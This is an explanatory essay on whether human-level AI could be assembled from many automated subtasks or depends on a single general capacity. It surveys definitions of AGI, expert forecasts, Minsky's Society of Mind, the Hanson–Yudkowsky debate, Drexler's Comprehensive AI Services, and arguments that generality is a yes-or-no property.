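# Whether human-level AI can be assembled from automatable subtasks, and whether general intelligence is a single property

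## What is meant by general intelligence, human-level AI, tasks and roles

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Researchers disagree about how it could be built. On the assembly view, engineers can build it by automating the many subtasks of human work and combining the results. On the single-capacity view, general intelligence depends on one underlying capacity that a system either has or lacks, and no collection of separate skills adds up to it. The disagreement draws on psychology, economics and computer science, but part of it is only about what words mean, so the terms need to be defined first.

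Take a research analyst at a small institute that publishes reports on housing. A report might take six weeks, and the work divides roughly like this:

1. choosing a question worth a report
2. planning the work to fit the deadline
3. finding data and earlier studies
4. judging which of them to trust
5. running the numbers
6. working out what the reader already knows and will doubt
7. writing the draft
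8. checking figures and citations
9. answering colleagues' questions
10. changing the plan when a finding upsets it

In this report, a task is a bounded piece of work with a result that someone can judge. A subtask is a task that is part of a larger task or of a role, and decomposition means dividing work into subtasks that different people or programs can do separately and then recombine. Some items on the list fit these definitions better than others. A colleague can check in an afternoon whether the citations are right, but it may not be clear whether the analyst chose a good question until a year after the report comes out, and people may still disagree then.

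The analyst's role is everything the institute relies on the analyst to do, including deciding what needs doing. Suppose the statistics office changes its definition of rent in week three. Nobody assigned the analyst the task of noticing the change, but the institute would be right to complain if the report combined the old and new figures in one chart.

### Three claims

General intelligence, in the sense used here, is ability across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. That leaves open whether one capacity underlies it. Discussions of the subject often run together three claims:

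- *Plurality:* general intelligence is not one thing.
- *Assembly:* a set of task-solvers could together reach human level.
- *Replacement:* automating every component of a role replaces the person.

Plurality is about minds, Assembly about what machines could do, and Replacement about jobs, so an argument for one does not by itself support the others.

Plurality could be true and Assembly still fail. The analyst's planning, writing and feel for the reader might be separate abilities, but depend on each other so heavily that a separately built checking program does badly unless it shares the memory of why the analyst picked that dataset. Assembly could also be true if Plurality is false, because even if one capacity lies behind everything a person does, machines might reach the same results by other means. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012)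 observe in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it could not readily apply that skill to any other problem without substantial human reprogramming. If there were such a system for every task, and the systems were properly connected, Assembly would be true whatever the human mind is like.

Replacement is a conditional claim about what would follow if machines took over every component of a role, so it can be true even if some component can never be automated. If no program ever learns to choose a good question, for example, Assembly is false but Replacement is unaffected. Conversely, Replacement could be false even if Assembly is true. Programs might match the analyst on all ten subtasks, and everyone else on theirs, while the institute's director still wants a person to answer for the report. A defender of Replacement can fairly reply that answering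 for the report was also a component and should have been on the list. But if the list can grow every time a replacement fails, Replacement becomes true by definition and can't be used to predict anything about a list someone has actually written down. None of this depends on Plurality, because the director may want a person to answer for the report whether the analyst's mind relies on one capacity or many.

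AI researchers give very different forecasts when asked about tasks and when asked about occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023. The pooled forecast from 1,714 respondents was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For every *occupation*, the pooled forecast from 774 respondents put the 50% date at 2116. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption. The gap surprised the survey team because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found a gap of more than sixty years.

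This doesn't show that experts reject Replacement. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed people's expectations, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents were thinking of adoption or physical work after all. The forecasts are also outdated. The same survey put even odds on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proposed proof, and its public model GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it.

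### Single and discrete

The single-capacity view holds that general intelligence is both *single* and *discrete*. "Single" means that one dimension, or one cause, underlies performance on many different tasks, and "discrete" means that general intelligence is either present or absent, with a threshold in between.

Engine power is a single property but not a discrete one, because it is one quantity that engines have more or less of. Whether a bicycle is rideable is closer to discrete, but it depends on several parts that do different things, such as the chain, wheels and pedals. You can't pedal the bicycle anywhere until the chain is on. Similarly, a mind might need memory, planning and language together, and become general rather suddenly when it gained the last of them, even though no one capacity explained the change.

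Evidence that abilities rise and fall together is relevant to whether intelligence is a single property, but hardly relevant to whether it is discrete. A sudden jump in what AI systems can do would be evidence about discreteness, and would leave open whether intelligence is single. A single dimension is also weaker evidence for a single cause than it looks, because one number can summarise the effects of many unrelated causes, as a consumer price index does.

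### Families of definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for what the large AI companies say they are building, has several competing definitions. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that Huang gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

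Some definitions of human-level AI are based on paid work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample from an American jobs listing included paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He answered colleagues who might find the test far too difficult by asking what they thought human-level AI meant.

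The employment test counts whole jobs and does not specify how machines come to do them, so one can accept it without accepting the assembly view. In the same paper's abstract, which Adams and colleagues reproduce, Nilsson argued against building special-purpose systems and for "educable" ones that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A few years later, in a set of lecture slides titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed skills that programmers had tried to build one at a time, including game playing, theorem proving and expert judgment, and asked whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI. He said only that we would have to wait and see which of the various approaches he surveyed in the lecture succeeded.

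Other definitions in this family count tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, sets the threshold at machines being "collectively able" to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks come from O*NET, a database of what current occupations require. The word "collectively" lets a thousand narrow programs qualify together, which is what Assembly describes. AGI Society is stricter and does not credit one system with abilities shown only by others. For example, the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, so it could not count as something Astra had done.

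The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires systems to outperform people with little supervision, but not at all economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, objects that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. It also objects that economic value seems to require deployment, so a law against machine paralegals could keep a capable system from qualifying.

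Some economic definitions of AGI leave out abilities. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions one that required $100 billion in profits. A sharp line was useful in practice because some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies dropped that clause in April 2026, along with the independent panel that would declare when AGI had been reached, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a statement published the day before that report, kept OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

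Other definitions cover the breadth of human thought, including unpaid activities such as writing amateur poetry, but leave out physical work such as dishwashing. Adams and colleagues set as their goal a system that could learn and match human performance across "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities"; a later version scores systems on ten listed abilities. The difficulty is deciding what a system has to match. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay on AI policy, objects that people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no one human level, and that an AI's profile of strengths may look nothing like a person's.

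*Artificial intelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two senses of "human-level" AI. In the strict sense, the AI must match people in each of the capacities that make up human intelligence. In the weaker sense, it need only match them in the aggregate. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* points out that if skills improve at different rates, the first system to meet the strict standard will be what we would usually think of as extremely superhuman, because its other skills will be far beyond human level by the time the slowest reaches it. The aggregate sense avoids this but requires weighing capacities against each other, and there is no general answer to how much speed at finding data makes up for poor judgment about which question to ask.

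The remaining family defines generality by learning. Morris and colleagues review one such definition from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which an AGI is not specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Nilsson's educable systems also belong here, and some researchers go further and measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Whether a machine qualifies can depend on whether the definition is economic or based on learning. A system built to do all ten of the analyst's subtasks, but unable to learn an eleventh, might do the job for as long as the job stayed the same, yet it would not be general under the learning definition.

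### Degrees instead of a line

Morris and colleagues wanted to stop treating AGI as a yes-or-no question. They compared nine earlier definitions and decided that a definition should judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, leave physical tasks out of the requirements, count potential rather than deployment, and describe a path instead of a single endpoint. Their resulting grid rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach that standard. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference between the two with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

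| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems at that level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
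| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may perform at a higher level on some. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were rated Emerging overall because they were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

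Morris and colleagues also use the grid to classify definitions of AGI, placing OpenAI's charter threshold at about the Exceptional level and Shanahan's definition at Competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, a standard that corresponds to Emerging. People could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they set the threshold at different levels. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that performance and generality are both continuous, so any line is ultimately arbitrary, though human level is a natural place to draw one. In 2024 OpenAI introduced its own scale, with five tiers running from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that the scale did not mention AGI, which left it unclear at which tier the company would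 claim to have achieved it.

The grid has six levels of performance but only two categories for generality, narrow and general. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks, and how many, a system must be able to do to count as general. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and we still call them intelligent. They treat some abilities as prerequisites, notably learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and would test for these alongside everything else. Someone who holds the single-capacity view will think it is wrong to list learning beside the other abilities, since on that view they come from learning.

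The phrase "most tasks" is also a problem for the assembly view, because it counts every task equally. A system could perform at the 90th percentile of skilled analysts on nine of the analyst's ten subtasks and be very bad at the tenth, choosing the question. Counting subtasks would rate it as Expert, but the institute would still need someone to choose the question.

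## The case that human-level AI can be assembled from subtasks

Someone who holds the assembly view would reply that choosing the question is one more subtask, and that a machine may learn to do it too. Extended to all intellectual work, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Premise: the intellectual work people do consists of subtasks.
2. Premise: for each subtask, some mechanism can do it about as well as people do.
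3. Premise: once mechanisms have done every subtask, no intellectual work is left over.
4. Conclusion: a large enough collection of mechanisms could do all the intellectual work people do, so it would be human-level AI.
5. Conclusion: every subtask that engineers automate is therefore progress towards human-level AI.

The strength of the premises depends on how large a subtask can be. If a whole role can count as one subtask, then work trivially consists of subtasks, but the second premise assumes that a mechanism can do a whole role, which is what the argument was supposed to show. If subtasks must be small, such as checking that a figure in the draft matches its source table, then some mechanism could plausibly do each one, but together they may not cover all the work. Something still has to decide that the figure needs checking, find the right table, and react sensibly when the two don't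 match.

A defender can add all of that to the list. The list then contains an entry like "decide what to do next, given everything that has happened so far", and it is no longer obvious that this entry is small or that a special-purpose program could handle it. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that the list leaves nothing out, or on whichever entry was added to make that claim true.

The last conclusion, that automating subtasks is progress towards human-level AI, holds only if the finished parts, or the methods behind them, end up in the system that reaches human level. Suppose engineers spend years on a chess program, and then a general learning system learns chess by itself in an afternoon. The engineers automated a subtask, but they may not have brought the general system any closer.

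### Minds made of mindless parts

One defence of the assembly view is that the brain is already a general intelligence built from unimpressive components. Brian Tomasik argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay first written in 2014 and last updated in 2019, though more loosely than the numbered version above. As a computer science student, Tomasik thought AI programs were a bunch of hacks that had nothing to do with real intelligence. Learning about cognitive science changed that opinion, because the brain's algorithms, looked at closely, could seem just as dumb. If brains get their abilities by combining such algorithms in complex and robust ways, then a brain differs from a narrow program only in degree, and "broad AI could emerge from lots of work on narrow AI" if people put the parts together correctly.

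Tomasik also argues that progress on individual components is progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that an AI might pass a threshold and suddenly be able to read and absorb the internet. Tomasik replies that if a program that reads like a ten-year-old can learn from the internet, an earlier one that reads like a six-year-old should already have learned something from it, and a company would have put that earlier program to work. He concludes that no crucial set of components must all be in place before general intelligence works. Partial versions are useful, and people or narrow programs can fill in for whatever is missing. For example, the analyst might keep choosing questions while software finds the data.

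This is a good argument against a sudden threshold, but a gradual process need not involve assembling parts, since a single capacity could also improve in small steps. Tomasik's reply to another objection has the same gap. A critic might object that bacteria would never have invented calculus, so there must be a difference in kind somewhere. Tomasik answers that bacteria left on a planet for long enough might evolve into animals that do invent it. Even if he is right, this shows only that small steps can lead from bacteria to mathematicians, not that a mathematician consists of separable skills.

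Tomasik acknowledges that the hard part of building a general system is connecting narrow modules into an agent that can work out which ability to use in each situation to pursue a larger goal. This is the weakest point of the argument, because a list of subtasks tends to leave that work out. Tomasik thought that the AI of the time still largely lacked common sense and the ability to plan in complex worlds, and in the same essay gave a median estimate of about ninety years until human-level AI. Language models that converse on any subject and carry out long tasks arrived much sooner than that estimate implied, but the argument that human-level AI can be assembled from subtasks does not depend on when it arrives.

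Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had described in more detail how the parts might be connected. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind is a large collection of small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. He called these processes agents, though they are much simpler than today's AI agents. The book's best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on agents that start the tower, add blocks to it and finish it. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, get it and put it in place, and those in turn rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder itself only switches other agents on and off, but together with all the agents below it, it can build a tower. Minsky thought that a mind needs no further ingredient and that its power comes from the diversity of its parts.

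If Minsky is right, no separate general intelligence coordinates the parts. Simple agents can coordinate other simple agents, and the connections between them settle conflicts, such as whether a child should keep building or go and eat. But Minsky's agents do things like grasp a block or notice that it has slipped, which are far smaller than the subtasks an employer would use to describe a job, and the same agents might take part in hundreds of different activities. One can accept, as most AI researchers do, that intelligence consists of unintelligent parts and still doubt that those parts are subtasks like "finding data" and "writing the draft".

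### Content or a master method

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, gives a different reason to expect AI to progress by accumulating parts. He argued about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, in a series of blog posts that began in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. They mainly debated whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but much of the exchange was about what makes a mind powerful.

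Hanson thought a mind's power comes from its content rather than its architecture. Issawiki's *Architecture* reports that he used "content" for a system's small, modular features and "architecture" for its most important and least modular ones. In a city, the architecture would include the street plan, and the content would be millions of people doing particular things in particular places. Hanson imagined someone building a better-planned New York in the desert and inviting the world to move in. He thought few would come, because a city works mostly by getting a great many details right. Similarly, he thought a mind is powerful because it holds a lot of knowledge, routines and strategies. Tomasik quotes another comparison from Hanson, in which a person in the year 1000 hears that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry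 and waving it about in the town square. Hanson thinks it is equally mistaken to picture one project inventing intelligence, because he considers "intelligence" just a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good modules.

The test case in the debate was a pair of programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko, from the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for finding new rules. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and learn by itself. Hanson found that reasoning plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was almost entirely fake, and proposed replacing every English word in the program with a random symbol to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before,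 but Cyc's statements about Paris and France would no longer be about anything. Hanson replied that you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random symbol.

In 2011 Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc still did not work even as well as Eurisko. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the live debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows that Cyc might still have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or in the wrong format. This is plausible, but if any failure can be explained by too little content, Cyc could hardly have counted against the theory.

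Yudkowsky replied more generally that even if AI needs content, Hanson is right only if there is also "no master trick to learning or producing content". Yudkowsky offered two candidates. One was learning itself, ideally by Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky conceded that no computer could do this over all possible hypotheses, so a real system would have to approximate it. The other was science. Chemists and biologists developed specialised skills, but they began from the same experimental method, and knowledge in both fields then grew far faster than before.

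Yudkowsky also compared people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and about five million years of separate evolution is too short to build much complicated new machinery. Yet chimpanzees don't outperform people in any branch of science by having more of the relevant content. A small difference in architecture seems to have let people produce nearly any sort of content.

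Hanson explained the same facts by culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so insights accumulated. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it, which would make the human take-off look sudden even without a major change in the brain. Science, on this account, needed a large enough community in regular communication. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the capacity for language might be the small difference Yudkowsky had in mind. Their views were also closer than the contrast between "one trick" and "a million details" suggests, since Yudkowsky estimated that researchers still needed about ten deep insights into intelligence.

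If there is a master method, the assembly argument's first conclusion, that some collection of mechanisms could do all human intellectual work, may still hold. The second conclusion is harder to defend, because the quickest way to get the collection would be to find the method and let it produce the parts. Yudkowsky later gave the example of a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without any game-specific design. Tomasik answered that the program scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than people on Ms. Pac-Man, where AI caught up only once Microsoft researchers built a system for that game alone. By 2020 DeepMind had a single learning program, Agent57, that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. It still had to train separately on each game, and it combined many refinements that researchers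 had added over the years, so both sides could cite it as partial support.

The same is true of language models. A fairly short program specifies how the model learns, and the model then acquires an enormous amount of detail from text. Issawiki's page asks whether a simple learning algorithm that becomes capable only after long exposure to the world counts as architecture or as content, and the debate has no agreed answer. Hanson was right that a powerful system would need a vast amount of content. Yudkowsky was right that nobody would have to type it in. (On the incidental predictions the two made along the way, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight edge.)

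Hanson's view also supports the assembly view less than it first appears to. Hanson describes minds as full of parts that "depend intricately on each other", like the citizens of a city, and says this is why nobody can redesign one from scratch. That supports making many small improvements to a working whole. But the more intricately the parts depend on each other, the less likely it is that building them separately and joining them at the end will work.

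### Generality as a property of a system of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has worked out the assembly view in the most detail. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task performed for a user, such as translating a document. Unlike a fixed list of subtasks, the model accounts for where new parts come from.

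The argument starts with how developers build a service. They select a task, design a system for it, train and test it, put it into use, collect feedback and release upgrades. Drexler stresses that learning to do something and being able to do it are separable. A citation checker for the analyst's institute could learn from thousands of marked reports during development, then check citations without learning anything further. The developers could pool any mistakes it made with those from every other institute that used the checker, and release one improved version to all. People can't share what they learn this way, since each new analyst has to learn the job again.

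A service stays within its task because of the objective it is trained on and because developers limit the information and resources it can use. It can still have broad knowledge. Translation benefits from extensive knowledge of the world, and Drexler argues that a system can have that knowledge and still only translate. On his account, strong pressure to perform well on one task even helps keep the system within it, by sharpening its focus. Broad knowledge matters for the assembly argument because it makes the parts less brittle than Deep Blue. A drafting service could know a great deal about housing, statistics and readers without having to run the institute.

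AI researchers also do tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running training and comparing results, and AI services can gradually take these over. These services then make it easier to develop others, including better services for AI development itself. Drexler calls this recursive improvement of the technology. It happens across many tools and teams and doesn't require any single program to rewrite itself.

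When no existing service can do a new task, the development services can produce one that does. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop capabilities, and locates that ability in the whole system. The range of services approaches completeness even though each service is bounded. Unlike a fixed set of programs for the analyst's ten subtasks, a system of services would meet the learning definition of generality if it could develop an eleventh program when someone needed it.

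The model therefore depends heavily on the development services. If one of them could produce a competent system for any task, it would look rather like the single general capacity that the model was meant to do without. Drexler responds that this work can also be divided, because optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and automated research can use many specialised tools. This is persuasive where someone can say what a good result would be, but less so for cases like the change in the definition of rent, where the difficulty is noticing that there is a new task at all. In Drexler's model, people supply much of the guidance on which tasks to take on and what counts as a good result. There are good safety reasons for keeping them involved, but to the extent that the system depends on their guidance, some intellectual work has not been automated.

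Hanson saw Drexler's claim as related to the argument against sudden AI takeover. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias, points out that Hanson had argued that innovation rarely comes in large lumps, while Drexler's claim was about tasks. Work might divide neatly into small tasks even if a single invention suddenly made it possible to automate most of them.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, agrees with much of it but objects that it neglected foundation models. These are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, a translator, a drafting assistant and a citation checker may all be the same model with different instructions.

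Drexler restated the position for language models in 2023. In *The Open Agency Model*, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them. Further systems then carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, which others monitor. *Role Architectures*, published the following month, assigns such roles to language models. Work is now divided by role, and one general model can fill many roles. This version keeps Drexler's claim that a useful system need not be one agent with its own long-term goals, but it gives up much of the idea that generality arises from narrow parts, because the model filling the roles is already general.

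### One agent in place of many services

Drexler's critics mostly accept that engineers could build services for a very wide range of tasks, but doubt that services would remain the best way to do the work. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection from the history of deep learning in his summary of the report, which shares the report's title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Researchers used to build vision and language systems in stages, with a separate method for each. They then found that training one network end to end, from raw input to final output, worked better because the network could learn its own intermediate steps. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. Shah expected structured services to come first, because they need less computing power, but thought that a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

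One reason this might happen is that services lose information when they hand work to each other. The separate checking program, for example, doesn't receive the analyst's reasons for picking a dataset. The designers can add a field for such reasons, but they have to foresee what the next service will need. A system that did both jobs would already have the information. Human organisations accept such losses because one person can't do everything and colleagues can't read each other's minds. A machine need not have either limitation, so the way people divide work may be a poor guide to how it should be divided among programs.

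On the other hand, the examples from vision and language are evidence that end-to-end training works well within a task, not that one system should do both translation and tax law. Drexler explicitly allows end-to-end training for individual services. He argues that general ability covers many tasks with many different inputs and outputs, so composing focused skills is the better way to get it. Foundation models have weakened this reply, because training on many subjects at once can produce a better starting point for each. But that result doesn't settle whether one model should then act as a single agent or fill separate roles.

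In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, found the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Ngo agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did, but thought Drexler underestimated how far the services might converge into something resembling one agent with goals. If customers want services that work together smoothly, developers will give them shared memory and let them call on each other without a person's approval. At some point, whether to call the result a system of services or an agent becomes a matter of taste.

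The critics question whether adding services one by one leads to the kind of AI that people will eventually use, but they don't refute the claim that human-level AI could be assembled. A collection of services might reach human level first and later be outcompeted by an integrated agent, roughly as Shah predicted.

### Automating a task by removing the need for thought

Katja Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, observes that people have often automated mental work with devices that do nothing mental, so automating a subtask may not add any mental ability to the collection. Someone making toast at a fire has to watch the bread, judge how done it is and adjust its distance from the heat. A toaster just holds the bread at the right distance for the right time. A person cleaning an oven identifies different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven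 just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits, but a rabbit-shaped mould contains all of that knowledge in its shape.

Grace gives an economic explanation for this. Flexible intelligence is useful for many things, so people have some available and apply it to whatever comes up. When a problem keeps recurring, it can be worth making a one-time investment in an inflexible tool that suits it exactly, which frees the flexible intelligence for something else.

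This helps the assembly view in one way, because the mechanism for a subtask can be much simpler than the human thinking it replaces. The institute could require every citation to carry a standard identifier and have a short script look each one up, without needing a program that understands bibliographies. But the script would not help with judging which studies to trust, because it contains nothing that could be reused for that task. A society could automate a large share of its subtasks by redesigning them and still make little progress towards a system with general abilities. The share of tasks automated is therefore a poor measure of how close human-level AI is, unless one also knows how the machines do them.

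Grace's examples come from a time when machine intelligence was expensive compared with metal. If a language model can read untidy citations for a fraction of a penny, the institute has less reason to tidy them, and more of the automation will be software that can also do other things. Where redesign is still cheaper, it works best on problems that recur in the same form. The institute might standardise its data feeds, citations and templates, automate most of the analyst's list, and still publish a chart that mixes figures based on the old and new definitions of rent, because the statistics office had never changed the definition before.

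## The case that general intelligence is a single capacity

The single-capacity view starts from the wide range of unfamiliar problems people can handle. They can usually cope with one that has never come up before, such as a new official definition of rent. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles under the sea, but each would die attempting the other's dive. People have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, in machines they designed themselves.

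Natural selection can't have given people separate instincts for building aircraft and submarines, because their distant ancestors built nothing much more complicated than a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that selection made people good at solving problems in general, and that people later applied the same ability to these machines. Chimpanzees lack this ability. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, points out that people have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. The argument compares species, so it doesn't depend on the general factor, which summarises how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

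Other explanations fit the same facts, including Hanson's appeal to language and accumulated culture. The submarine fits this explanation rather well, because it depended on metallurgy, pumps and physics that many people worked out over centuries. A person without that knowledge could dive only as deep as their lungs allowed. Someone who holds the single-capacity view can reply that culture is useful only to a creature that can learn almost anything from it. A chimpanzee with a lifetime's access to an engineering library would not learn to build a submarine. But the ability to learn from others might itself be a fairly narrow adaptation, for copying and speech, that happened to make everything else possible.

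Brain size is another candidate, which Yudkowsky and Soares take seriously in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025). They note that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger, so AI might need only a little more scale to match people. They also think AI might lack some important component, and that nobody knows which is right. If size is the explanation, a single quantity underlies the range of things humans have achieved, but it grows by degrees.

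The human range is therefore good evidence that something widely applicable separates people from chimpanzees, but weaker evidence that it is a single capacity. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to a "poorly-understood combination of abilities". In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* they agree that it does, but argue that the skills overlap substantially. They also say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not even play checkers, whereas a variant of the first algorithm to master Go broke records in chess, and the same algorithm did very well at Atari games, though it still couldn't go to the shop for milk.

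### Generality as a yes-or-no property

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defends the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The post is mainly about why advanced AI would be hard to control, but its conclusions depend on this claim.

Ruthenis starts with an analogy from computer science. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A system that falls just short cannot do some of those computations, however fast it runs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also appealed to Turing machines to argue that human intelligence is general.

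According to Ruthenis, human thought has a similar property. People can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe, then treat it as a single object and build further concepts from it. A chess player learns to see a long series of moves as a strategy, and an economist sees a mass of traders as a market. Markets follow different rules from traders, but people can learn those rules too. If everything in the universe has some mathematical description, then people can in principle understand all of it, given enough memory and paper. Ruthenis argues that any general mind would need this power, because a mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with summaries, and it can't know in advance what concepts the next summary will require.

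As well as forming new concepts, a generally intelligent mind must be able to plan with them immediately. Ruthenis asks the reader to imagine losing all memory of tic-tac-toe, hearing the rules again, and having an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Most people would win easily. They might play some practice games in their heads, but first they would see from the rules that the centre square is worth having. Ruthenis thinks other animals can't do this, because they learn what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time, by trial and error.

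Ruthenis describes a language model that is told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and correctly adds 3 to it. The model can do this with an unfamiliar word because it has a ready-made slot for the names of variables. With enough slots, at every level from arithmetic up to "do philosophy", a system just short of general intelligence could handle nearly any request without ever forming a new concept. It could deal with the new definition of rent, since official definitions often change and its training data would include other cases, but it could not have invented the idea of a price index.

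A system just past the line might look no different from one just short of it. Its general part could be weak at first, with little computing power or influence over the rest, so its behaviour would still come mostly from the ready-made slots. Ruthenis expects a dramatic rise in ability once the general part takes over, but accepts that near the line it is very hard to tell from outside which side a system is on. This makes the theory hard to test where it differs from rival theories.

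### Objections from the commenters

The most persistent critic in the comments, cfoster0, accepted the analogy with Turing-completeness but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, such as Rule 110, a rule for recolouring a row of black and white cells. Once a system is Turing-complete, further progress comes from more memory and better programs, and good programs are as hard to find as before. If minds are similar, many animals and the neural networks of 1995 may already have passed the equivalent threshold, and no great jump lies ahead.

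Ruthenis replied that the planning method is useful only on top of a rich model of the world, which those early networks lacked. If general intelligence needed no such foundation, researchers would have programmed it by hand last century. This reasonably explains why a simple method might have stayed hidden, but it also attributes most of a mind's abilities to accumulated knowledge, which is close to what Hanson believed.

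Cfoster0 objected that the person in the tic-tac-toe example already has language, has played other games and knows what a rule is. An animal with the same planning method but none of this background couldn't receive the instructions. Ruthenis answered that language and culture are impossible without the yes-or-no property, so explaining the human advantage by culture still relies on that property. This answer assumes the point in dispute. Cfoster0's account doesn't need the property, and the tic-tac-toe example doesn't show that it exists.

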